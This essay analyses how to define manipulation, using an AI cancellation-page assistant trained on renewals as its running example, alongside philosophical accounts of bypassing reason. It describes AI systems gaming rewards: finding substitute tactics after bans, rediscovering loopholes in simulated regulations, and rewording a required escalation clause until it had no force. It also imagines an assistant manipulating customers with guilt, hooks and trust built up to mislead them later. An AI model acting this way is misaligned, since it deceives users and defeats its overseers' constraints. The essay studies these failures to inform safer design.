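# Defining manipulation by its effect on rational agency rather than by listed tactics

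## What do the two kinds of definition say?

Manipulation is a form of influence that writers usually place between honest argument and open force. Definitions of it fall into two broad groups. A tactic-based definition identifies manipulation by a list of methods, such as false deadlines and guilt trips. An agency-based definition identifies it, whatever the method, by its effect on the target's rational agency, which is the capacity to form beliefs, weigh reasons and act on the result. The difference now matters in practice to AI developers, because a system that learns by trial and error to change people's minds may find methods that nobody has listed.

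Suppose a company sells storage for family photographs and puts an AI assistant on its cancellation page. The company trains the assistant by giving it one point when a conversation ends in a renewal and none when it ends in a cancellation. During training, the assistant tries many wordings, and the ones that score well become more frequent. A customer then tells the assistant that she wants to cancel because she hardly uses the service.

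The assistant could tell the customer that she uploaded 900 photographs this year and that the free plan she is moving to holds 500. She can check both numbers and decide how much they matter. This is rational persuasion, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe as offering someone reasons to evaluate. Or the assistant could disable the export button and tell her that the company will erase everything tonight unless she renews. Susser and colleagues call an influence coercion when it limits a person's options so that the only rational one is the one the coercer intends. The customer still reasons well in this case, and renews because she correctly concludes that she has no better choice.

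Now suppose the assistant writes, "After all the memories we've looked after together, you're leaving already?" This gives her nothing to assess and takes no option away. If she renews, it is because she feels bad about leaving, and most people would call the message manipulative. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative language models, similarly distinguishes persuasion, which can work through reasons a person consciously evaluates, from manipulation, which exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgments. It is less clear that all influence without argument or force is manipulation. A friendly greeting also influences the customer in this way, and few people would object to it.

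Some apps already send messages like these. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied six apps that offer conversation with a simulated friend or partner. They had a language model chat with each app and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used at least one of six tactics to keep the user talking, including guilt, pressure to answer and ignoring the goodbye. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, used none.

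### A list of tactics and an effect on agency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with a case in which Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. He has tried giving her reasons, without success, and he is unwilling to use force. The entry lists ten things he might do next, including making her feel guilty about her preference, nagging her, exaggerating the advantages of his option, threatening to sulk or withdraw his friendship, and making her doubt her judgment so that she relies on his.

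Irving's repertoire, lightly edited, would make a tactic-based definition, under which an influence is manipulative if it appears on the list. An agency-based definition would judge each tactic by what it does to Tonya's thinking, whatever the tactic is called. Both approaches can appear in one document. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company wants its Claude models to behave, gives false urgency, exploiting emotions, threats and dishonest persuasion techniques as examples of manipulating users. Elsewhere it describes manipulation as influence through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency".

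The two approaches agree on most easy cases but can differ on others. Suppose the photo company bans false deadlines, guilt trips and threats, and the assistant tells the customer, "Before you go, I found something in your account I'd like to show you." She waits, and it shows her a picture from 2019, then offers another. Everything it wrote was true and it used none of the banned tactics, so the list allows the message. Under an agency-based definition, the judge (the person or model that decides whether a message counts as manipulative) has to consider how the message kept her there. If she stayed because she was curious about what it had found, and the picture has no bearing on whether the storage is worth its price, then the message bypassed her reasons for leaving and counts as manipulative.

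That reading can be challenged, because she may just have been curious and could have closed the window at any time. De Freitas and colleagues tested such hooks in one experiment, in which 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six replies. People sent 0.23 further messages on average after a plain farewell, 0.93 after a needy reply ("I exist solely for you, remember?"), and 3.60 after a "before you go" hook, the most of any condition. Curiosity helped explain the hook's effect, but enjoyment did not. So people stayed without expecting to like what came next, which fits the suspicion that the hook did something other than give them a reason to stay. But the participants were new to the chatbot, and a customer of ten years might respond differently.

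De Freitas and colleagues include this hook in their typology, under fear of missing out. They drew up the typology after reading the messages the apps had sent, and anyone can add a tactic to a list once somebody has noticed it.

A list of tactics can also prohibit a message that an agency-based definition allows. Suppose the customer's brother keeps his photographs on her plan and she has forgotten this. The assistant truthfully writes, "Your brother will lose his pictures if you cancel." She feels guilty and renews. A list that bans inducing guilt would prohibit this message, but an agency-based definition would allow it because the guilt comes from a fact that bears on her decision and that she would want to take into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that if Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, then perhaps Irving does not manipulate her by making her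 feel guilty about it.

An obvious repair is to ban only *undue* guilt. Several entries on Irving's list already have a qualifier of this sort, such as when he exaggerates advantages or induces an emotion that makes his option seem more appropriate than it is. To apply "undue" or "exaggerates", a judge needs some view of what the facts support and what the person has reason to feel. Applying "false deadline" requires much less, because the judge can check whether the offer really ends tonight. Many lists are therefore less purely tactic-based than they look, and the entries that seem most discerning rely on an agency-based standard.

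### Whether anyone has to intend it

The photo company's assistant can be manipulative even if nobody at the company wanted it to be. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the comparable example of a fitness assistant that its developers train to maximise engagement, which might withhold the risks of excessive exercise or exploit users' worries about their bodies. Much simpler software can also become manipulative without anyone intending it. In an A/B test, a website shows two designs to different visitors and keeps the one that performs better. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) describes how a designer who wants only a "good" page can automate such tests and end up with an exploitative one.

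This is awkward for definitions that require intention. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional and covert influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Read strictly, that definition could exclude the subscription assistant, unless the assistant itself has intentions or the company's carelessness can substitute for them. Philosophers have proposed both of these answers, and a third, that machines manipulate only in a looser sense of the word. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), an early paper on how language models could go wrong, drops the intention requirement. A definition based on the effect on agency can drop it too, because the damage to the customer's reasoning is the same whether or not anyone intended it.

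### What manipulation is and when it is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two easily confused questions: which forms of influence are manipulative (the identification question), and when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question). Suppose Tonya, a captured terrorist, has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, her interrogator, plays on her fears to learn where it is. He manipulates her, but hardly anyone would say that he should have let the bomb go off. Susser and colleagues also think manipulation may be justified in a much milder case, where a cafeteria plausibly manipulates its customers by putting healthy food at eye level.

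The philosopher Allen Wood objects to defining manipulation as wrongful influence, which would settle at once what manipulation is and whether it is wrong. He argues that moral argument should start from objective facts about a situation that give us reasons to condemn it, and a word that already implies condemnation cannot supply those facts. The definition is also impractical, because a judge using it would have to decide whether each message was wrongful before classifying it. Counting everything between argument and force as manipulation, and condemning all of it, would leave rational persuasion as the only legitimate way to influence anyone, which few people accept.

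The subscription assistant shows another reason to keep the questions separate. The customer might renew out of guilt, then break her phone a month later and have only the stored copies left. She would be better off for having renewed. If that result meant she hadn't been manipulated, the company could defend many of its renewals by pointing to customers who were later glad of them. If the questions are kept separate, the message was manipulative when the assistant sent it, and the good result affects only how much anyone should mind.

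### What would close the loophole

Agency-based definitions differ over what the injury to a person's agency consists in, and most of them use one of three criteria.

- **Bypassing or impairing reason:** an influence is manipulative if it changes what a person believes or does by going around their capacity to weigh reasons, or by making that capacity work worse.
- **Lack of consent:** an influence is manipulative if the person has not agreed to it and would not agree if they understood what was happening.
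- **Endorsement:** an influence is manipulative if it leads people to choices they would not endorse under improved but realistic conditions of thought, which Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls "semi-ideal".

All of them lean to some degree on the idea of autonomy, or self-government, about which theories differ.

A list of banned tactics has a loophole that these criteria might close. The assistant is an optimiser, a system that searches many options for the one that scores highest on some goal. When the company bans its best tactic, the assistant tends to switch to the nearest unblocked strategy, the most similar option that the ban does not cover. A definition closes the loophole if it passes three tests.

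To pass the test of *coverage*, a definition must catch tactics that nobody foresaw without catching everything. *Alignment of Language Agents* concedes that its broad definition of manipulation also includes stories that play on the emotions, jokes that depend on a momentary false belief, and films with a plot twist. A company that enforced such a definition would leave its assistant little room to be pleasant.

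*Applicability* is whether judges can apply a definition to real messages and mostly agree on the verdicts. Lists do well by this standard. Two coders sorted the companion apps' farewells with a reliability of at least 0.91 on every app, where 1 is perfect agreement, although outsiders might do worse than researchers who had worked out the categories themselves. Anthropic also acknowledges that clear rules make violations easier to identify, but warns that rules often fail to anticipate every situation. Agency-based criteria do less well. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), argues that "bypassing rationality" is harder to apply than a simpler criterion such as hidden influence, and that it misses real cases and flags innocent ones. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that any proposed definition is difficult to test.

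Counting the targets' complaints would have been a poor way to identify manipulation in the farewell experiment. Among the participants who wrote back and whose conversations the researchers coded, about a third reacted negatively when the chatbot pretended to grab them by the arm. Only 4% reacted negatively to the "before you go" hook, even though it kept people talking far longer.

The test of *resistance to reshaping* is whether the influencer can alter the standard it is judged by. A list mostly passes, since the assistant cannot change the company's rules by talking to a customer. An agency-based definition is more exposed because it refers to the customer's own reasoning, consent or considered views, which the assistant can influence. Irving uses this kind of tactic when he makes Tonya doubt her judgment so that she will rely on his. Suppose the photo assistant does the same over several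 months, occasionally remarking that the customer tends to cancel things and regret it. When she later thinks about leaving, she distrusts the thought and renews. If a judge asks whether she endorses the decision, she sincerely says yes.

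## Why does banning listed tactics leave room for substitutes?

A ban on false deadlines leaves the photo assistant's reward unchanged, so training still favours whatever else produces renewals. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes the general pattern. A system scores its options with a utility function, U. The programmers find they dislike the highest-scoring option, X, so they add a penalty, P, which they hope covers X and everything like it. The system now maximises U − P, and its new best option, X′, is often very similar to X but just different enough that P doesn't cover it.

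Arbital's example is an AI that maximises human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. Once it is capable enough to think of giving people heroin, it plans to do so because that scores higher. When the programmers penalise heroin, it switches to cocaine. When they penalise every prohibited drug, it starts looking for a new one. Several rounds later, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. The programmers penalise that too, so it goes back to helping with the garbage and stays harmless until it is too capable for anyone to edit if it resists. Then it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

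A company should worry when its system stops producing new manipulative tactics after earlier ones are banned. The programmers may conclude that their list is complete, when the system has only run out of substitutes it can currently generate.

### What each ban costs

Suppose the photo company measures how much each kind of message raises the renewal rate among customers who try to cancel, with these invented results. A false deadline adds 12 percentage points, and a guilt-inducing message adds 11. A true but one-sided comparison adds 10. It lists everything the free plan lacks but omits that the customer has never used any of those features. A plain explanation of both plans adds 6.

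| What the company has banned | The assistant's best remaining message | Points added to renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | False deadline | 12 |
| False deadlines | Guilt | 11 |
| False deadlines and guilt | One-sided but true comparison | 10 |
| All of the above | Plain explanation | 6 |

Banning false deadlines lowers the assistant's score by one point, and banning guilt lowers it by one more. The assistant turns to honesty last, and this would take more bans than the table suggests, because a real assistant would have other messages worth between 10 and 6 points. The "before you go" hook might be worth 9 and flattery 8. The company would have to think of each of these and ban it before the plain explanation scored highest.

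The bans do some good. If a plain explanation would add 6 points, the other 6 points that the false deadline adds are the company's gain from manipulation. Two bans reduce that gain from 6 points to 4, so the company loses its two most effective tactics but keeps two-thirds of the gain.

Raising the penalty doesn't help much either. If the company deducts two points for a false deadline, the assistant switches to guilt, which scores 11 against the deadline's 10. It would make the same switch if the company deducted 200 points. Once the penalty is large enough to make the assistant switch, its size no longer matters, and what the assistant switches to depends on the other options available.

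### When to expect substitutes

One of Arbital's three conditions for this pattern is that the system chooses its actions by their consequences, or runs some other search that could find X′ for the same reason it found X. The photo assistant meets this condition even if it never plans, because training by trial and error is a search over messages. An assistant that explained how to cancel and received no reward for renewals would be much less likely to find a substitute.

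The domain must also be rich, meaning that X has too many relevant neighbours for anyone to be sure of describing them all. For example, nobody can check every sentence that might make a customer feel bad about leaving. Tic-tac-toe is not rich in this sense, because a programmer who wants to keep a player out of the centre can check every other square and confirm that none works like the centre.

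Finally, the programmers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Chess is complicated too, but its rules define a win, so nobody has to keep revising what a chess program is rewarded for. The photo company has no such definition of a good conversation about cancelling. If it had one, it could reward conversations that met the definition and drop the list.

Where these conditions are weaker, patching can work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes coding exercises that a model could pass by recovering a leaked solution. The developers had an agent search for such exploits, and it found many that their clean-up procedures had missed. They repeated the process until the agent found no working exploit in any exercise. A more skilful agent might still find one, but a software environment has a limited number of places where a solution can leak. A developer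 can also test whether a given route works, which is harder for the photo company to do with its assistant's messages.

### Two cases of rules under pressure

Eurisko, an early program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, found substitute tactics in a public competition. It designed fleets for Traveller, a futuristic naval war game in which players spend a trillion credits on ships under more than a hundred pages of rules. According to Lenat's own account in *Nature of Heuristics III* (1983), Eurisko won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. Almost all the other entrants brought about 20 ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

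One of its tricks involved fuel tenders, the supply ships that every fleet had to hold back from the battle. Lenat explains in a companion paper that his side used warships as tenders, so that a damaged ship at the front could trade places with a fresh one at the rear. The rules explicitly allowed this, but players had tried it only in desperation. The directors slowed these exchanges for 1982. Lenat writes that the rule changes introduced more loopholes than they eliminated. In one of the new ones, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

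Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, based on an interview with Lenat, that the directors announced the final rules only about a week before the 1982 tournament. Eurisko won again. The organisers then told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983.

Eurisko had help from Lenat, who went through its output every morning, removed ideas he thought were bad, and claimed about 60% of the credit for the first win. The case also suggests that the "nearest" substitute may not resemble what was banned. Most ships in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armour, which is close to the opposite of the 1981 design. A rule of thumb that Eurisko had worked out from its simulated battles, that the best designs are nearly but not quite extreme, carried over to the new rules. Banning guilt might likewise lead the photo assistant to use flattery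 or jokes, which a company would miss if it watched only for milder forms of guilt.

More recently, Liu, Mou and colleagues (*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, 2026) trained a language model to score well in simulated institutions governed by written rules. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, their system wrote a new rule against it, and any later strategy that broke the rule earned nothing. For 32 of the simulations, they took real regulations and removed the amendments that regulators had added to close known loopholes. Without being told to look for loopholes, the model rediscovered 61% of those the amendments had closed. The same model found 43% when it was given the growing list of bans but no further training.

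In five of these simulations, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The model kept finding loopholes throughout. In the pharmaceutical patent simulation, it found 64 while the list of bans grew to 58. Most of the highest scores came early and many later strategies scored poorly, so the bans probably hindered the model. But the later strategies often complied with the wording of a ban while keeping the mechanism behind the original exploit, which the researchers attribute to bans that targeted only the visible way of scoring. A list that bans deadlines and guilt trips one at a time has much the same problem, because both work by giving the customer something other than a good reason to stay.

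Liu and colleagues also multiplied the penalties for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by up to 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole but found about as many in total. Another language model ran the simulation and judged whether each strategy matched a known loophole. The researchers treat the results as evidence for a mechanism and don't claim to measure real damage.

Substitution can be as simple as a paraphrase. In an experiment in *SPLICE* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote a text classifier's instructions to raise its score. One clause required the classifier to escalate certain texts, which lowered the score. When the researchers told the optimiser not to edit that clause, it never deleted the clause, although it had done so 223 times in another condition. Instead, it reworded the clause until almost no force was left. Under the version it finally selected,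 the classifier escalated only 1.4% of the texts it should have. A company that checked only whether the clause was still there would have missed the change.

### Changing the goal, or learning the rule behind the bans

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped pioneer training from human feedback, replied in a comment on the Arbital article that nobody should build a system that maximises X while an ad hoc penalty rules out some bad solutions. Such a design looked "totally doomed" to him, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would build one. He argued that people who want something they cannot explicitly define need a system that does not maximise something explicitly defined. He took this as strong agreement with the article's basic view. The article's author wanted AI systems to choose among approved strategies rather than among everything not yet banned, and suspected that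 the designs Christiano preferred would also end up searching a rich space for a maximum.

Christiano's advice seems right, but his prediction looks less certain. Renewals are easy to count and a list of bans is easy to write, so a company could build the photo assistant without deciding to build a doomed design. His objection also applies to an agency-based rule, because "maximise renewals, but never bypass the customer's reason" has the same form as "maximise renewals, but never use guilt." The agency-based rule covers more and may leave fewer substitutes, but the assistant would still search for whatever gets past it. The company would do better to change what it rewards as well, perhaps by scoring the assistant on how accurately customers understand their options instead of on renewals.

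Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, proposed treating the bans as examples from which a system could learn. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. The programmers forbid it to break white vases, but then it breaks a blue one, so they forbid that too, and so on through the colours. Armstrong wanted the robot to infer the general rule behind these bans, which is that it should not break vases. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, describes the wider ability as safely extending a concept or goal defined in one context to a more general one.

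The general rule is obvious in the vase example, but the photo company's bans fit several different rules. Suppose the company has banned false deadlines, guilt trips and one-sided comparisons. The assistant might infer that it should never get a renewal by bypassing the customer's reasons, which is roughly an agency-based definition. It might instead infer that it should never make a customer uncomfortable, and then it would not tell her that her brother will lose his pictures. Or it might infer that it should avoid messages that the company's reviewers notice, which fits every ban on the list. Armstrong saw this danger and asked whether a system could learn from patches without just learning to manipulate the people who write them.

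Examples of permitted messages would rule out some of the bad inferences. If the company marks the message about the brother as acceptable, the assistant can no longer conclude that causing discomfort is always forbidden. Arbital argues that examples may not be enough, because a short word can stand for something very complicated. The word "poisonous", for example, covers a set of molecules that has no simple description. This argument is probably weaker now that language models learn from human text. Because of that training, Anthropic expects its Claude models to reason with human concepts by default. A model that already has a concept of manipulation might need only a few examples to connect the company's bans with it.

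A model can have a concept and still apply it poorly. When Liu and colleagues asked their trained model whether its own strategies were exploitative, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found. Corrections can also spread too far. *PatchBench* (2026) tested methods that steer a model to refuse a harmful request it had previously answered. The methods that best extended the correction to similar harmful requests often made the model refuse harmless ones too. On one small model, the method with the strongest correction scored 3.1 points higher than a more selective method on harmful requests but 27.4 points lower on harmless ones.

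Anthropic worries that a narrow rule can teach the wrong general lesson. If it trained Claude to always recommend professional help for emotional topics, even when this did not help the person, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about that person. Similarly, an assistant that learned only to avoid guilt trips might learn that its job is to avoid complaints.

### What lists do well

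A list is still the quickest way to stop a tactic that everyone recognises. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on systems that exploit their scoring, notes that a hard constraint can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than regularisation, which discourages large changes in behaviour without forbidding any particular one. If the photo company's software blocks every message whose deadline does not match the billing records, false deadlines stop immediately. Nobody has to define autonomy first, and an outside auditor can run the same check.

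Lists also give advance notice of what is banned. A designer who reads "no false deadlines" knows before writing a message whether the company allows it, and laws that blacklist particular sales practices give businesses the same certainty. Notice can also help an optimiser. In *Win by Silence* (2026), a language model revised plans to raise their score, and a checker withheld the score whenever a plan failed to meet a list of obligations and listed the missing ones for the model. The model's next revision fixed the problem in 47 of 54 cases. But on 10 occasions, a plan passed every listed check while still skipping steps.

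Anthropic says clear rules also don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. It thinks they make most sense when errors are very costly, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of firm commitments would create an incentive to manipulate. A company that judges its own assistant's messages has reason to take the point about manipulation seriously. An assistant trained to persuade could probably argue well that a message respected the customer's reasoning, but it would find it harder to dispute the date an offer ends.

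## What does it mean for influence to bypass or impair someone's reason?

To decide whether a message respected the customer's reasoning, a judge needs to know what counts as disrespecting it. According to Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the most popular answer goes back to the philosopher Lawrence Stern, who described manipulation as subverting or bypassing a person's rational or moral capacities.

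In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) describes the rational capacities as those that let a person check and revise her beliefs by the rules of logic, compare her options against her beliefs and values, adjust those beliefs and values when she learns something new, and act on her judgement about what she has most reason to do. An influence bypasses these capacities if it changes what she does without engaging them. It subverts or impairs them if it engages them but makes them work worse.

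### Going around reason

The clearest cases of bypassing reason are mostly imaginary. If a cinema flashed the words "Drink Coke" too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience then bought more Coke, their reasoning would have played no part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example but warns that popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate the power of subliminal messages. Conditioning may also bypass reason. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) repeats a story in which the students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. If the story is true, Skinner moved without concluding that he had a reason to move.

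If manipulation had to bypass reason literally, Irving could use every tactic on his list without manipulating Tonya, because she can think about each one before she responds. The photo assistant wouldn't count as manipulative either, because a customer has to read and understand its written messages before they can make her feel guilty. A rule against literal bypassing would allow the assistant to send everything it has tried so far.

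A looser version requires only that the person not notice the influence. Susser and colleagues define hidden influence as influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. This covers many techniques that don't resemble the cinema case. For example, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says that 90% of patients survive than if she says that 10% die. A patient who hears the survival rate still deliberates, but probably doesn't notice that the wording affected the decision.

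Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are harder to explain if manipulation has to be hidden. When a teenager asks for a new phone every evening at dinner, her parents know exactly what she is doing. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. That fits Iago, who in Shakespeare's *Othello* poses as a friend to the man he is destroying, but the teenager's parents know her intention too. The political theorist Gregory Whitfield requires only that manipulators be able to plausibly deny their intentions, which the teenager can't do either.

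The customer who reads "After all the memories we've looked after together, you're leaving already?" can also see that the assistant wants her to stay and is appealing to her feelings. A defender of the hidden-influence account could reply that she doesn't see that training selected this seemingly spontaneous remark from many wordings because it raised renewals. But training would select a plain explanation of the two plans in the same way if the company banned everything that worked better, so by this reasoning the honest explanation would be covert too.

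### Non-rational influence and fitting emotions

The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". One way to develop his idea is to say that manipulators introduce non-rational influences into a person's deliberation, whether or not the person notices them. On this view, guilt trips and nagging count as manipulation.

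A lot of harmless behaviour influences people partly or wholly by means other than reasons. A picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may tell a smoker nothing new and work by frightening him. Someone who asks a bully to imagine being bullied appeals partly to feeling. A candidate who wears a suit to an interview hopes to make a good impression, although one day's clothes say little about how she will work. Cohen adds the smile that people give a clerk when they want good service, and argues that the problem extends to language. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a taunt. The listener works out which from the speaker's tone and manner, which aren't offered as reasons. If every such cue bypassed reason in the relevant sense, all speech would be manipulation.

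Calling these influences manipulative but innocent wouldn't help the photo company, because the company would still need to know which of its assistant's manipulative messages to stop.

Another response is to stop treating emotion as the opposite of reason. Fear is a sensible reaction to the risk of lung cancer, so a picture that produces it may help a smoker appreciate a fact he already accepts. On this view, an appeal to emotion can count as rational persuasion when the emotion fits the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is circular, because we were supposed to use the idea of bypassing reason to identify which emotional appeals are manipulative, and now we need to know something very close to that before we can apply it.

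The objection is right, but the question is at least more specific now. A judge comparing the messages about the customer's brother and about shared memories can ask what the customer would have to feel guilty about in each case. Her brother would lose his pictures, but the assistant has not looked after anything with her in a sense that would make leaving a betrayal. Other messages are harder to classify. If the assistant truthfully tells a widow that she will lose pictures of her husband, her grief fits the facts, but it is also why the message works so well.

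### Manipulating someone with good reasons

Gorin thinks every version of the bypass-or-subvert view is false, because someone can manipulate a person while giving her only good reasons. He tests several meanings of "subvert". If it means causing a state of mind that disrupts reasoning, such as panic, the view leaves out a doctor who wants a patient to turn down a treatment and truthfully tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, knowing that she would insist on it if he said that 90% do. The doctor exploits a bias the patient already has without causing any disruptive state of mind. Gorin therefore considers a broader meaning, on which an influence subverts a person's rational capacities if it stops them from performing their function. On the broadest reading, that function is to guide her towards whatever she really has good reason to do.

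Gorin tests this reading on a case he calls Trust Me. A man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months, and wants her to trust him enough to believe it. Until then, he gives her sensible advice and sound arguments, makes true claims she can easily check, and criticises people who lie. Just before the two months are up, he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. His friend has reasoned well from good evidence throughout. But Gorin thinks that if she later read about the plot in the man's journal, she could reasonably say he had been manipulating her all along. Gorin's explanation is that manipulators care only about whether a reason works, so they use good reasons whenever those work best.

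An AI assistant could do something similar to many people at once. It might give customers accurate help for a year to build trust, so that they are more likely to believe a misleading message when their renewal comes up. A judge who looked at each helpful message separately would find nothing wrong. But she could still catch the misleading message when the assistant sent it, so the problem for the definition is smaller than it might seem. She would miss only the preparation, and Trust Me is unusual because nothing happens beyond the preparation. Some readers may also doubt that two months of good advice manipulated anyone, and say instead that the man had a bad plan he never carried out.

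People can also reason well from true claims and still reach the wrong conclusion because someone has kept a relevant fact from them. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes Anna, who is discussing abortion with Bob and hopes to persuade him of her strongly pro-choice position. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make him wary of that position. She believes the facts don't justify such wariness, so she avoids mentioning them.

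Breakey calls this rational manipulation and sets five conditions for it. Anna must be trying to persuade Bob of something, and she must sincerely think it is true and justified. She must know of accurate information that he might take as important evidence against it. She must deliberately leave that information out because she fears it would mislead him. Bob must have no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

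The condition about Bob's expectations excuses a lot of ordinary selling. People expect salespeople and politicians to present only the evidence for their own side, so they know to look elsewhere for the rest. Breakey also excuses a speaker who has time only for the points she thinks most important. The photo assistant's one-sided comparison omits that the customer has never used any of the features she would lose. Whether the company can defend this as ordinary selling depends on how the assistant presents itself. A customer who clicks on a banner that says "Keep your plan and save 20%" knows she is reading a sales pitch. If she asks a friendly assistant which plan would suit her, she may reasonably expect it to tell her about both sides, and Breakey thinks rational manipulation can occur when expectations are unclear in this way. He also observes that people persuade better when they seem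 to be honest brokers, so training the assistant to win renewals would probably push it towards seeming neutral.

The assistant may not meet the sincerity condition, since its training does not depend on whether renewing is a good idea. This does little to help the company's case, because Breakey does not claim that an argument is permissible whenever it fails one of his conditions, and hiding evidence against a claim seems worse when one doesn't believe the claim.

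Bob reasoned properly from the information he had. To include his case, a definition has to cover what goes into someone's reasoning as well as how she processes it.

### Making reasoning worse

Several philosophers define manipulation by its bad effect on deliberation, without requiring that it bypass reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jason Hanna, who suggests that at least some manipulation involves intentionally using non-rational means that worsen the target's deliberation. On this view, a frightening picture on a cigarette packet is not manipulative if smokers tend to underestimate the danger of smoking, because it improves their deliberation.

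Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that manipulators use a person's ability to reason to undermine her efforts to respond to her reasons. She may fail to do what she has reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. The second kind of failure helps explain the case of the customer who renews out of guilt and is later glad she did because her phone breaks. She had a good reason to renew, the value of a spare copy, but the assistant got her to renew for a different reason.

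Gorin's own proposal is that manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons. As Cohen sets it out, one person manipulates another if he deliberately influences her to do something, without coercing her, and one of these conditions holds:

- He believes that she lacks sufficient reason to do it.
- He believes that she has sufficient reason, but this is not what motivates him.
- Her having sufficient reason does motivate him, but he deliberately leads her to act on some other reason.
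- He uses a means of influence that does not reliably track reasons, such as background music or a preset option.

The man in Trust Me now counts as a manipulator, because his friend's good reasons are not what motivates him to advise her. But the same condition is awkward to apply to the photo assistant, whose training rewards renewals whether or not the customer has reason to renew. If that amounts to a motive, then even a complete and honest explanation of the two plans is manipulative when the assistant gives it to win a renewal. A company that screened messages with this definition would have to block all of them. This result could be a reason to reject the definition, but it could equally suggest that the fault lies in the reward, which screening messages would never fully correct. Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence suggests a similar conclusion.

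Cohen raises two other objections. He argues that the definition is too broad, since a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder does not reliably track reasons but manipulates nobody. He also argues that people need a prior sense of what manipulation is before they can apply the definition. In one example, David truthfully tells Dina that a party would be good for her career, while hoping that she will bring a friend he wants to date. Cohen sees no manipulation if Dina asked for David's advice, but he thinks David manipulated her if he approached her knowing that she was interested in him. David gives the same good reason with the same ulterior motive in both versions, and nothing in the four conditions indicates that it matters who started the conversation.

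Anne Barnhill and Robert Noggle describe the damage in terms of ideals for a person's mental states. Noggle compares a manipulator to someone operating levers for belief, desire and emotion. Ideally, a person believes what is true, attends to what is relevant, and most wants to do what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions suit the situation and draw her attention to what matters in it, as fear does when a tornado is coming. The manipulator tries to move at least one lever away from its ideal setting. Barnhill adds that the person must fall short of an ideal in a way that is typically, or in this context probably, against her self-interest. This would give the photo company a defence if most customers benefit from keeping a backup.

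Noggle uses sulking to show how someone can distort another person's attention without changing what she believes. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. Gretel already knew that, but he is trying to make her give his wishes more weight than she should when the choice is hers.

Noggle also uses the idea of levers to argue against tactic-based definitions, since the same technique can be manipulative in one setting and benign in another. A vivid description of starving children plays on the emotions, but it may also help someone give the children's suffering the weight it deserves. A psychologist can use conditioning to instil a desire that her patient believes he has reason to have, or one he believes he has no reason to have. A list of techniques will misclassify some cases, because whether an influence is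 manipulative depends on whether the influencer is trying to move the lever towards the ideal or away from it.

Cohen argues that people can be manipulated even when all three levers stay where they should be. In his example, Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D because it would benefit Daphne. Gabby is indifferent between D and option A. Daphne thinks gradual steps are her best chance, so she gives Gabby good arguments for B, later for moving from B to C, and finally for D. Gabby reasons well at each step and ends up with an option she never objected to, but she doesn't know that Daphne planned the sequence. The photo assistant might similarly suggest that a customer pause her plan instead of cancelling it, then offer her a discounted month, and then propose a full renewal. A defender of Noggle could reply that Gabby was missing a relevant fact, Daphne's plan. But then many negotiators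 would also count as manipulating people by not announcing their strategy.

### Pressure and weakness of will

Parents who give in to a nagging teenager may have no false beliefs or inappropriate emotions, so nagging is a problem for accounts based on faulty mental states too. Some writers describe this kind of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but agrees because he wants a better relationship with the doctor. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Most writers who discuss pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation, which leaves open what it has in common with trickery.

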